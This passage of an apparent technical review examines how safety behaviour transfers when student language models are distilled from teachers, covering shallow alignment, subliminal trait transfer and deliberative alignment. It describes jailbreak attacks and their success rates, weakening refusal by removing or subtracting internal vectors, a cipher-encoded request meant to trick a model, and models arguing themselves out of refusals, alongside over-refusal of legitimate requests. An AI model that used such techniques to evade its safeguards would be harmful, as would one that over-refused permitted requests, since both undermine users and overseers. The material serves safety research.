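The student trained on reasoning also writes out its reasoning at run time, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation. In a smaller experiment, a student trained on step-by-step reasoning alone did only slightly better than one trained on refusals, failing on 30% of role-play requests compared with 31.5%. The failure rate fell to 11% when the guidelines also required the model to assess its reasoning for safety, and to 4.5% when they required the final answer to follow from that assessment.

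Another result bears more directly on whether the students could use a rule. Wang and colleagues attacked each student with a second model that kept rewriting its request until it got through. They then repeated the test with a new instruction in front of the request, telling the student to watch for harm even in imaginary situations. The instruction made no difference to the 8-billion model trained on refusals, which failed on 96% of requests both times. The student trained on reasoning went from 68% to 14%. At 70 billion weights, the corresponding changes were from 94% to 84% and from 58% to 4%. There were only 50 requests, but the differences are large. Training on refusals had left students that made little use of a stated rule even when they had it in front of them. (Anthropic has since made a related comparison, between training on good actions and training on the reasons for them.)

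### Why the first few words change most

Refusals are easy to learn because nearly all of them start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, and 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave the same instructions to the base model from which Meta had made it, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. When they started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model could already finish a refusal, so it only needed to learn to start one in order to look safe.

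To find out whether safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base models one token at a time. For a request x and a harmful answer y, they measured

KL( p_safe(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ),

the divergence between the two models' predictions for token k when both have the earlier part of the harmful answer in front of them. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts much the same continuation as the base model. As the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer's opening, the safety-trained models completed it more often, and the rate climbed from near zero to over 50%.

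Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training examples. People who write example answers don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the loss function. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for each token of the example answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. Training raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the first token of a refusal and 0.95 to each later token. Then 1 − p is 0.99 for the first token and 0.05 for each later one. Training therefore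 mainly changes how the answer starts, because the model could already predict the rest.

Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that a base model becomes almost certain of each token once an answer is under way. Their measurements support that assumption only loosely. On 256 harmful instructions, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, a later token still gets about half as much correction as the first, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than in the proof.

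A different account comes from Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a 2026 follow-up to Qi and colleagues' work. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because everything after them depends on them, while a late token counts only towards its own prediction. To find where training stopped short, they look for "base-favored tokens", which are the tokens that the base model still considers more likely than the safety-trained model does. At position t of an answer, these form the set

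Bₜ = { v : p_base(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) > p_safe(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) }.

Harmful contexts had about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth position onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

The counts are hard to interpret as a measure of unfinished training, because even a perfectly trained model would have base-favored tokens. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so if safety training raises the probability of any token, it must lower the probability of others, and those others are base-favored by definition. Base-favored tokens are also most numerous at the start of the answer, where training changed the model most.

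Bach and colleagues obtained better evidence by lowering the scores of base-favored tokens while Llama-3.1-8B was writing. The share of harmful answers after a forced opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. They then trained the effect into the weights by distillation. The teacher's score for each token was 1.2 times the safety-trained model's score minus 0.2 times the base model's, which extends the change that safety training had already made. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this distillation, with a further penalty on base-favored tokens, reduced harmful answers after forced openings from 23% to 0.5%. Qi and colleagues' method, which trains the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, reduced them to 0.8%.

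Shallowness in this sense describes how far into an answer the training reaches, which is separate from how well the student decides whom to refuse. A student could apply the privacy rule perfectly when choosing its first word and still be unable to recover if that word came out wrong. But shallowness does suggest another reading of Wang and colleagues' sampling results. If the first few tokens settle the whole answer, then drawing 64 answers is like drawing 64 openings, and one opening that happens to begin a refusal is enough to produce a complete and fluent one.

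Other training methods affect tokens later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, with a version that introduces the examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond. The changes from its training were spread over the assessment and peaked around the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens. A student that sees only final answers can't learn from this assessment because it isn't in the training data.

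### Traits that the answers do not show

So far, students trained on answers alone seem to learn less than the teacher's rule. But work on "subliminal learning" shows students picking up things that no reader could find in the answers. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

1. The researchers give a teacher a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that tells it to love cats.
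2. They have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers, and throw out any response that contains anything but numbers.
3. They train a student on the numbers, without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

This is context distillation on irrelevant data. The trait leaves a trace in the numbers that people can't read. According to the summary of earlier work in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student removes most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroys the effect.

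The teacher and student also have to start from the same or nearly the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to transfer preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between two model families, Qwen and OLMo, in both directions, and found no transfer. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. This kind of transfer therefore probably could not have occurred in Zhang and colleagues' students, which came from different families than o1-mini. It could occur in ordinary context distillation, where teacher and student are the same network.

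A proposed mechanism explains why the weights matter. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites evidence that a system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activity. The student learns to add a similar vector as it learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. A student with different weights does not pick up the trait, because the same vector means something different in its network.

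Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, applied this to safety. They weakened refusal in two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by subtracting a vector associated with refusing. The weakened teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of each model on the answers. A control student trained on answers from the normal teacher. The measure of transfer was

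τ = (unsafe rate of student − unsafe rate of control student) / (unsafe rate of weakened teacher − unsafe rate of normal teacher),

which is 0 if the student inherits none of the teacher's lost safety and 1 if it inherits all of it.

With the strongest intervention, the Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful test prompts. Its student did so on 60% and the control student on 6%, which makes τ about 0.61. For Llama, τ was 0.25 to 0.32 at the two strongest settings and near zero at milder ones. When the Llama teacher gave unsafe answers to 45% of harmful prompts, its student did so on only 5%.

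This training included no harmful requests, so the students cannot have copied answers to them. But a teacher with weakened refusal may answer harmless questions more eagerly and with fewer warnings, and a student could learn that manner from the wording, which would be a simpler explanation than a hidden signal. Konig and colleagues note that they did not test vectors in random directions, a comparison that would show whether the effect is specific to refusal. They also used only 100 test prompts and a single automated judge.

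In experiments by Nief and colleagues, subliminal learning appeared only when they used LoRA with a moderate number of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the text around the question. A Qwen student trained to prefer wolves named them 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training and 13% of the time with an empty one, compared with 9% for the original model. Konig and colleagues used a form of LoRA throughout, so training all the weights might reduce the transfer they found as well.

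A preference for cats is much simpler than a privacy rule, and even real transfer can be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the trait itself. For example, a teacher told that its favourite colour is emerald may produce a student that prefers a neighbouring colour. If a safety prompt also acts on the teacher roughly as one fixed vector, the student might inherit a general caution about personal information more easily than the distinction between Maria Keller's home and Jonas Weber's workshop. Konig and colleagues only weakened refusal, so their experiment doesn't show whether caution would transfer as readily as a lack of caution.

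## Training on the teacher's reasoning

If a developer keeps the teacher's reasoning in the training set, the student learns from that reasoning as well as the verdict. When the teacher cited a rule in its reasoning, the training example includes the rule and its application to a case, even though the policy document has been removed. The best-known method of this kind is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024 and used to train its reasoning models, starting with o1.

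### Deliberative alignment step by step

The method starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but not on any safety data. Such a model would try to find a stranger's home address if asked.

1. The developer collects prompts and assigns each to a safety category, such as extremism or violence.
2. For each prompt, the developer puts the part of the policy that covers its category into the system prompt.
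3. The model reasons about the prompt and answers it, and its chain of thought refers to the policy.
4. A judge, which is another language model that has the policy, scores the results, and the developer keeps the best ones.
5. The developer deletes the system prompt, which leaves the user's prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
6. The model from the start of the process trains on these examples through SFT.
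7. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts without the policy, and the judge scores the answers against it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People write none of the example answers. The same network is the teacher in step 3 and the student in step 6, so the first six steps amount to context distillation with the reasoning left in.

In the privacy example, the teacher might note that the policy permits help with finding businesses, that Jonas Weber advertises his workshop to customers, and that the user has a violin to repair. It would then give the address. This reasoning remains after step 5, so the student does not have to infer the rule from the answers, as OpenAI complained that models trained on labels must. Older methods can also use a written standard. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a list of principles, but the model being trained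 sees only the resulting labels. In *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, Scott Alexander sums up the newer method as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought.

### What the training rewards

Write x for the user's prompt, c for the teacher's chain of thought and r for its final response. In step 6, the student's loss on one example is

L(θ) = − log pθ(c | x) − log pθ(r | x, c).

The first term falls as the student gets better at writing the teacher's reasoning from the prompt alone. The prompt doesn't include the policy, so the student has to supply the rule's content from its weights. The second term falls as the student gets better at producing the teacher's answer with the reasoning already in its context.

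The first term covers far more text. If the reasoning runs to 400 tokens and the refusal to 12, then 97% of the tokens that the student learns to predict are reasoning. The student can predict most of them well by learning the usual pattern of safety reasoning, in which the teacher restates the request, names a category, and reaches a verdict. It could therefore still be matching patterns, now in its reasoning as well. For example, it could see a personal name beside the word "address", write that the policy forbids locating private people, and turn Weber's customer away, misapplying a rule it had quoted correctly.

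Filtering by the judge also changes what the student copies. Suppose the teacher applies the rule correctly in 80% of edge cases, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct results and 20% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted examples that are correct is then

0.76 / (0.76 + 0.04) = 95%.

A student trained on these examples may apply the rule better than its teacher, which helps users but lowers the student's fidelity to the teacher.

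The filter only removes errors that the judge can recognise. If both teacher and judge mistake every sole trader for a private person, the filter keeps the refusals to Weber's customers and throws out the correct answers. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries more generally that an early mistake could become entrenched, because the model's own judgments feed into its further training and people check the results only outside that loop.

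Reinforcement learning relies less on imitation, since the student writes its own reasoning and the judge scores the outcome. OpenAI doesn't show the judge the chain of thought at this stage, because a model penalised for bad reasoning might learn to hide that reasoning without changing its behaviour. The drawback is that the judge can't reward the student for citing the right rule in its reasoning. Two students that decline to give out someone's address earn the same score, even if one misremembered the policy and refused only by luck.

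That fits poorly with the introduction to OpenAI's paper, which says the approach ultimately trains models to be "right for the right reasons" (reprinted in English in *LLMs之o3*, a Chinese translation and commentary). Step 6 does train the student on reasons, but step 7 rewards it only for being right.

### What OpenAI reported in 2024

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two sets of prompts. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, which the researchers combined with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around safety training. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Developers had often had to accept more refusals of harmless requests to prevent models from complying with harmful ones. O1 achieved a better tradeoff between the two than the other models did.

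A student that had only become more cautious would do well on StrongREJECT and badly on XSTest, so the result is evidence that o1 did not just learn to over-refuse. It is weaker evidence that o1 learned the policy, because the four models came from three companies with different policies and training data, and o1 was built to reason at length before answering. Mowshowitz observes that o1 did somewhat better when it used more compute, so part of its lead probably came from thinking longer. He also points out that people had designed the jailbreaks against models without deliberative alignment. Attackers had not yet had much chance to look for weaknesses in the reasoning itself.

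One of OpenAI's examples illustrates what the training can do. A user who runs a pornography site asks for a payment method that the police can't trace. He writes the request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text, identifies the attempt to trick it, finds the rule against facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses. A student that relied on English keywords would have found none in the encoded request.

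OpenAI also tested this more systematically. It left encoded and non-English prompts out of the safety training, evaluated the model on them, and reported strong generalization. That is evidence against simple word matching, because the Arabic word for "address" shares no letters with the English one. But a cipher or a translation doesn't change the substance of a request. A student that refuses to locate anyone, in any language, would handle the harmful prompts in such a test correctly and still turn away Weber's customers.

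Safety reasoning learned in English may also not carry over well to other languages. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* argues that reasoning models learn to think in the language of the prompt, so a student that has seen safety reasoning only in English has no practice producing it when a user writes in another language. If so, translating the reasoning as well as the prompts should help. BlueDot presents this as an interpretation of its results, not a proof.

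The researchers ran ablations, removing parts of the training and comparing the results, to find out which part was responsible for the model's behaviour. According to the introduction reprinted in *LLMs之o3*, training on the reasoning gave the model a strong starting tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning refined it. Neither stage alone explains o1's behaviour, so we can't treat its scores as a measure of how well a student can copy a teacher.

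### The policy in the weights or in the prompt

The comparison most relevant to distillation is between the trained model and one that has the policy in its prompt. OpenAI seems to have made this comparison. *Enterprise Analysis*, a commentary on the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an ablation in which a model that received the policy only at run time did significantly worse than the fully trained model.

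OwnYourAI, which sells custom training, concludes that giving a model the rules is no substitute for training it. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the judge helped the trained model twice, first as a filter and then as a source of rewards, while the other model was given the policy but had no practice using it. A developer could give the untrained model some of the same help by having it answer several times and using the judge to pick one answer.

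If the student did better than a model reading the policy, the full method did more than transfer what was in the prompt. That is a success for the developer, but it doesn't show how much was lost in step 5. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare the student after SFT alone with the teacher on each prompt, testing the student both without the policy and with it restored.

*CS 2881r Can We Prompt Our Way to Safety*, a study from outside OpenAI, compares safety prompts with extra safety training inspired by deliberative alignment. It uses two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. One student was built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, so a difference between them may come from the base models rather than the safety training.

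### Seven teachers and six students

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* later applied the method to covert actions such as lying, and Anthropic used the method's SFT stage as a baseline for another way of teaching a spec. The most detailed study of how teachers and students differ is by Pathmanathan and Huang, published in April 2026.

The researchers used seven reasoning models as teachers (1.5 to 70 billion weights) and six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as students (0.5 to 14 billion), making 42 pairs. The prompts covered eight kinds of harm, including privacy violations. Each teacher was given the relevant policy and reasoned about the prompts, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the results. The researchers then deleted the policies, trained the students on the remaining text, and added a round of reinforcement learning.

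Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but some of the safer teachers produced less safe students than weaker teachers did, even when teacher and student derived from the same base model. Reinforcement learning did not remove the gap. Earlier work had linked the problem to the difference in size between teacher and student, but across these 42 pairs, neither size nor the teacher's own safety predicted how safe the student was.

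If students learned to apply the policy as their teachers did, better teachers should produce better students. The mismatch therefore suggests that students learned something else from their teachers. But filtering may explain part of the mismatch. Llama Guard had already removed the harmful answers from every teacher's training set, so a weak teacher's remaining examples may have looked much like a strong teacher's.

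The students did pick up other weaknesses. When the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the strongest student, trained on reasoning from the 1.5-billion-weight teacher, it lost 48% to 57% of its score on tests of general ability. These were school mathematics problems and questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Training on safety prompts had changed how the model reasoned about unrelated subjects. The smaller teachers sometimes produced safer students, so a developer who measured only safety might have chosen the teacher that most reduced the student's general ability.

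After training, the students were also harder to jailbreak. Pathmanathan and Huang attacked two of them with PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, here for up to eight rounds. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests against the original 1-billion-parameter Llama model and on 68% after training. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate fell from 68% to 18%. Pathmanathan and Huang didn't train a student on the same prompts with refusals but no reasoning, so these figures don't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of additional safety data.

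Llama Guard is a weak point in the design because it filtered the training set, supplied the reward in reinforcement learning and classified the test answers as safe or unsafe. Any type of harmful answer it fails to flag could have entered the training data and then been missed in the test results. The main results also report only attack success and general ability, not over-refusal.

### One student, safe and unsafe answers

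The researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves a fair amount of randomness. The student answered safely more than half the time on many of the prompts it had failed in a single attempt. Even its unsafe answers usually came with the kind of reasoning it had learned.

This is stronger evidence of ability than Wang and colleagues' best-of-64 test, because here the safe answers had to be in the majority.

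A majority count is still a poor measure of what a user would see, because users receive one answer at a time and an attacker can ask again. A student that answers a prompt unsafely 30% of the time has only a 6% chance of doing so in five or more of eight draws, while a student that does so 70% of the time has an 81% chance. The count therefore exaggerates whichever way the student leans on each prompt. The main results also don't show how often the teachers were inconsistent on the same test prompts, so the students may have learned some of their inconsistency from the teachers.

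Unsafe answers lay closer than safe ones to the student's pre-distillation version. Pathmanathan and Huang measured this as the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, averaged over all L tokens of the prompt and response:

D = (1/L) Σ KL( p_student(· | t₁…tₗ₋₁) ‖ p_original(· | t₁…tₗ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over l from 1 to L, and t₁…tₗ₋₁ are the tokens before position l. A low value means that the student was predicting much as the original model would have done.

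The researchers conclude that the unsafe answers come from habits the student had before training and never lost, but a simpler explanation is possible. Training taught the student to cite policies and refuse, so its predictions changed most on text of that kind. An answer unlike anything in the training set would tend to be closer to the original model's predictions, whatever caused it.

A control experiment gives their view some support. When they compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with their predecessors in the same way, distance from the predecessor was almost useless for picking out safe answers, so not all further training produces the pattern.

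### Choosing among eight answers

If unsafe answers resemble the original model's, a developer can draw several and keep the one that resembles them least. Average KL divergence turned out to be a noisy guide, because most tokens in an answer have no bearing on whether it is safe. Pathmanathan and Huang got better results from the networks' internal activity at the last token of the response. Writing h for the list of numbers that describes this activity in the twelfth layer, they computed

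similarity = (h_student · h_original) / ( ‖h_student‖ ‖h_original‖ ),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They then kept the answer with the lowest similarity. The table shows the average change compared with drawing a single answer, after SFT.

| Which of eight answers they kept | Attack success, DAN | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Score, school mathematics | Score, MMLU |
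|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Furthest from the original by KL | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Least similar internally | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |
| The one the student was most certain of | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |

The changes are relative, so a fall of 28.2% would take an attack success rate of 40% to about 29%. The most surprising result is in the last row, where keeping the answers the student was most certain of made the student much less safe, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether it had applied the policy.

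The researchers describe the loss of general ability as minimal, but an 11.4% drop on MMLU is noticeable. The developer also has to generate eight answers and run the original model on each, which uses up much of the compute that distillation was supposed to save. Choosing among answers barely helped against the PAIR attack, whose success rate went from 68% to 66% against the Llama student and stayed at 18% against Qwen.

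After reinforcement learning, keeping the least similar answer still reduced attack success by 21.9% on DAN, 35.3% on WildJailbreak and 48.0% on StrongREJECT, so rewarding the students for safe answers had not removed their inconsistency. Keeping that answer also lowered scores by 5.3% in mathematics and 9.7% on MMLU. Choosing by the KL measure now raised attack success on two of the three tests.

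These averages call for some caution. After reinforcement learning, choosing at random among the eight answers raised attack success on WildJailbreak by 25%, although a random choice should make no difference. That fluctuation is not much smaller than the 35.3% improvement on the same test. The results on the other two benchmarks are more convincing because random choice changed little there.

### Whether the written reasoning settles the decision

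An inconsistent student might use its reasoning to reach a decision, or it might decide first and then write reasoning to fit. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four reasoning models with public weights. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, had each model write five chains of thought per prompt, and then sampled five answers from each chain. An automated evaluator scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

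They compared the spread of scores over all 25 answers with the spread among answers that shared a chain of thought. If one chain always led to refusal and another always to compliance, the scores could have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall but zero within each chain. In all four models, fixing the chain removed a substantial part of the variation. For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003.

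The reasoning text therefore almost determines the outcome, at least for that model. This doesn't prove that the rule caused the outcome, because a chain of thought that ends with a decision to refuse will lead to a refusal regardless of the reasoning before it.

To see when the decision was made, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 prompts on which different chains had led to opposite outcomes, cut the chains off after each sentence, and had the model write the rest ten times. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a student of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence was often enough to settle the outcome. On a request about identity theft and stolen cards, the model refused all 15 times when the reasoning began with the observation that someone was asking the model how to commit the crime. When the reasoning began as though the model itself were trying to work out how someone might do it, the average compliance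 score was 0.98.

A safety policy would not distinguish between those two openings. They describe the same request but differ in whether the model treats it as a question from another person or as a puzzle of its own. The researchers then gave the same sentences to a Qwen-based student of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.13 after the first opening and 1.00 after the second. Both students may have inherited the association from their teacher. If so, they inherited a surface pattern in the wording of the reasoning rather than the wording of the request.

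These two students had learned from about 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and DeepSeek documents no safety training for them. GPT-OSS-20B's decision formed more gradually over the chain of thought. When a user asks how to equip a fentanyl laboratory, for example, the model cites a policy on "illicit behavior" before it refuses, although the user's message contains no policy. Its weights had evidently kept at least the outline of the rules. The contrast fits the idea that training on policy-based reasoning teaches a model to weigh a request before deciding. But GPT-OSS-20B also has a different architecture and, unlike the DeepSeek students, went through reinforcement learning, and either difference could be responsible.

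Reasoning appears to change how refusal works inside the network. In chat models that don't reason, researchers can usually disable refusal by removing a single direction from the model's internal activity, with little effect on anything else. When Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this on the four reasoning models, harmful compliance rose less reliably, and scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared fine-tuning with and without reasoning on three models of 8 to 9 billion weights, and found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the training method as well as the safety data.

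Reasoning can also lead a model away from the rule. Research presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, found that models can reason themselves out of refusing requests they had recognised as harmful. In the privacy example, a model might write that Maria Keller is a private person and that giving out her address could put her at risk, then suppose that the user is an old friend who has lost touch with her, and give the address. The model has stated the rule correctly, but the rule has no effect on its answer. A student that has learned to write in this format can use its reasoning either to apply the rule or to argue its way around it.

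## Students that reason less than their teachers

A student trained by deliberative alignment still reasons before it answers, so the developer saves only the compute needed to process the policy in the prompt. The reasoning often takes more compute, and the developer can reduce that too by training the student to give the teacher's decision immediately or after much less reasoning.

### Why some decisions take several steps

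Suppose a user asks in ROT13, a letter-shifting cipher, where Jonas Weber repairs violins. To apply the privacy rule, a model has to decode the message, recognize it as a request for an individual's address, find the clause on private people, and check whether the exception for businesses covers a man who works from home. Each step requires the result of the previous one.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. A step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. If the network has L layers and each step takes m of them, the number of dependent steps that fit in before the next token is at most

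L / m.

A model with 32 layers that uses 8 layers per step can take four steps, just enough for the request about Weber. It would have no layers left for a fifth, such as checking whether the user has revealed a different motive. Written reasoning removes this limit because the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in at the first layer, and can use all 32 layers for the next step. Real networks do not divide into steps this neatly, but the theory supports the same conclusion. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that reasoning lets a model solve problems that a direct answer could solve only with a much larger network, or not at all.

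A student can get around the limit by remembering instead of computing. If it has seen enough encoded requests, it may associate "nqqerff", which is "address" in ROT13, directly with refusing. This takes one step instead of four and is often right, but it relies on the surface pattern again, so the student turns away Weber's customers. Lack of room for the full procedure is therefore another reason a student may learn a shortcut, in addition to those that come from the training set.

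### Early results on skipping the steps

Yu and colleagues at Meta ran the best-known early experiment, *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). Psychologists call slow, deliberate thinking System 2 and fast, intuitive thinking System 1. The researchers had Llama-2-70B-Chat carry out multi-step procedures, deleted the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give the final answers directly. They had no answer key, so they kept only the answers on which the teacher's repeated attempts agreed.

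Three of the four procedures still worked when the student answered immediately: rephrasing a question before answering it, removing biased or irrelevant text from a prompt, and comparing two responses criterion by criterion. The fourth, step-by-step reasoning about school mathematics, did not, and the student performed far worse than its teacher.

On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the model scored 30% when it answered directly and 44.5% when it rephrased the question first. The student scored 98%. On a puzzle about a coin that people flip or leave alone, the model scored 56% when it answered directly and 77% when it rephrased first, and the student scored 76%.

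The student scored 98%, but it did not faithfully reproduce its teacher's behavior. On at least 53.5% of the test questions, the student was right and the teacher was wrong, so the two can have agreed on at most 46.5%. Most of the improvement must have come from filtering the teacher's answers and practising one narrow task.

Later methods mostly shorten the reasoning instead of removing it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists several from that year. One uses context distillation to train the model to follow an instruction to be concise without being given it, which shortened reasoning on a standard mathematics test by 57% to 59%.

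### What the student loses when the teacher knows the answer

Kim and colleagues studied what is lost when reasoning gets shorter. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, 100 math problems that it usually got wrong. They varied how much help the prompt gave and counted uses of ten words that tend to mark doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

Without help, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem and used 183 of these words. With a full worked solution in the prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used nine. Writing this way makes sense for a model that can already see the answer, but it becomes a problem when a student that can't see the answer learns to do the same.

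To test that, the researchers made two training sets of 800 correct responses each. The model had written one set unaided and the other with the solution in view. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set and gave both copies new problems.

| Score (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Trained on its unaided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
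| Trained on responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The tests are mathematics competitions and a collection of competition-style problems. Training on confident, correct solutions reduced the model's score by more than half on the two hardest tests.

On-policy training reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When the teacher had the full solution, the student's score fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, which rewards correct answers and has no such teacher, raised both scores slightly. Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's increased the damage, because the teacher then became more confident as the student did.

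The confident responses were also much shorter, so the student may have done worse because it had less text in which to reason, rather than because it expressed less doubt. Kim and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by penalising the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. Responses also became shorter, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

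*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by much the same team, used an instruction instead of a solution. The researchers told two models to reason without expressing doubt, then trained each on 800 of its own correct responses. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, one model's score fell from 13.3% to 6.7% (four correct answers to two) and the other's from 16.7% to 3.3% (five to one). These drops are consistent with the later results, but with so few problems they would be weak evidence on their own.

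Confident reasoning did no harm when the test resembled the training set. On chemistry questions, self-distillation produced shorter responses and better scores than reinforcement learning, but the 2,400 questions were of only six types. Kim and colleagues then varied the number of mathematics problems in training. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, the short responses began to limit the training score. At every training-set size, the students did worse than the original model on unfamiliar competition problems.

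A developer who distills a safety procedure could run into the same problem. The student would use a fraction of the compute and do well on the kinds of request in its training set, but fail on a request involving a sole trader or a set of photographs because it no longer checks whether the obvious reading is wrong. This is an inference from results on mathematics. Kim and colleagues point out that expressing uncertainty matters for safety, but they did not measure refusals.

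One reason to expect a weaker effect is that a policy gives the teacher much less information than a worked solution does. It doesn't specify who Weber is or why someone wants his address. When Kim and colleagues gave the model a solution without the reasoning behind it, the model still used 160 of the doubt words, close to the 183 it used without help.

Some safety teachers get more than a policy. Shi and colleagues also gave theirs the harm category of each request, and every request in the set was an attempted jailbreak. A teacher that sees the label "privacy violation" has little reason to consider whether the user might have a legitimate purpose, such as running a business. The student later sees the request without the label. A developer could measure the effect of the labels by training one student from a teacher that sees them and another from a teacher that doesn't, then comparing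 the students' errors on edge cases.

### Reasoning only about adversarial prompts

Shi and colleagues propose EASE, a method for training a student that reasons only some of the time. They designed it for small models that run on phones and similar devices, where a few hundred extra tokens per answer are a burden.

1. The developer trains the student as in the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, with 10,000 jailbreak prompts and a 14-billion-weight reasoning model as the teacher.
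2. The developer runs the original student, from before step 1, on 10,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and picks out 1,500 that it failed to refuse.
3. The student from step 1 trains on teacher reasoning for those 1,500 prompts, together with direct refusals of 1,000 plain harmful requests and direct answers to 1,750 ordinary ones.

The last step teaches the student when to reason. Shi and colleagues tested three students with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the table compares this method with training on the final answers alone and with deliberative alignment, which makes the student reason about everything.

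| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Tokens, StrongREJECT | Tokens, WildJailbreak | Tokens, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 42.8% | 8.4% | 67 | 666 | 29 |
| Answers only | 1.6% | 23.3% | 6.1% | 24 | 310 | 30 |
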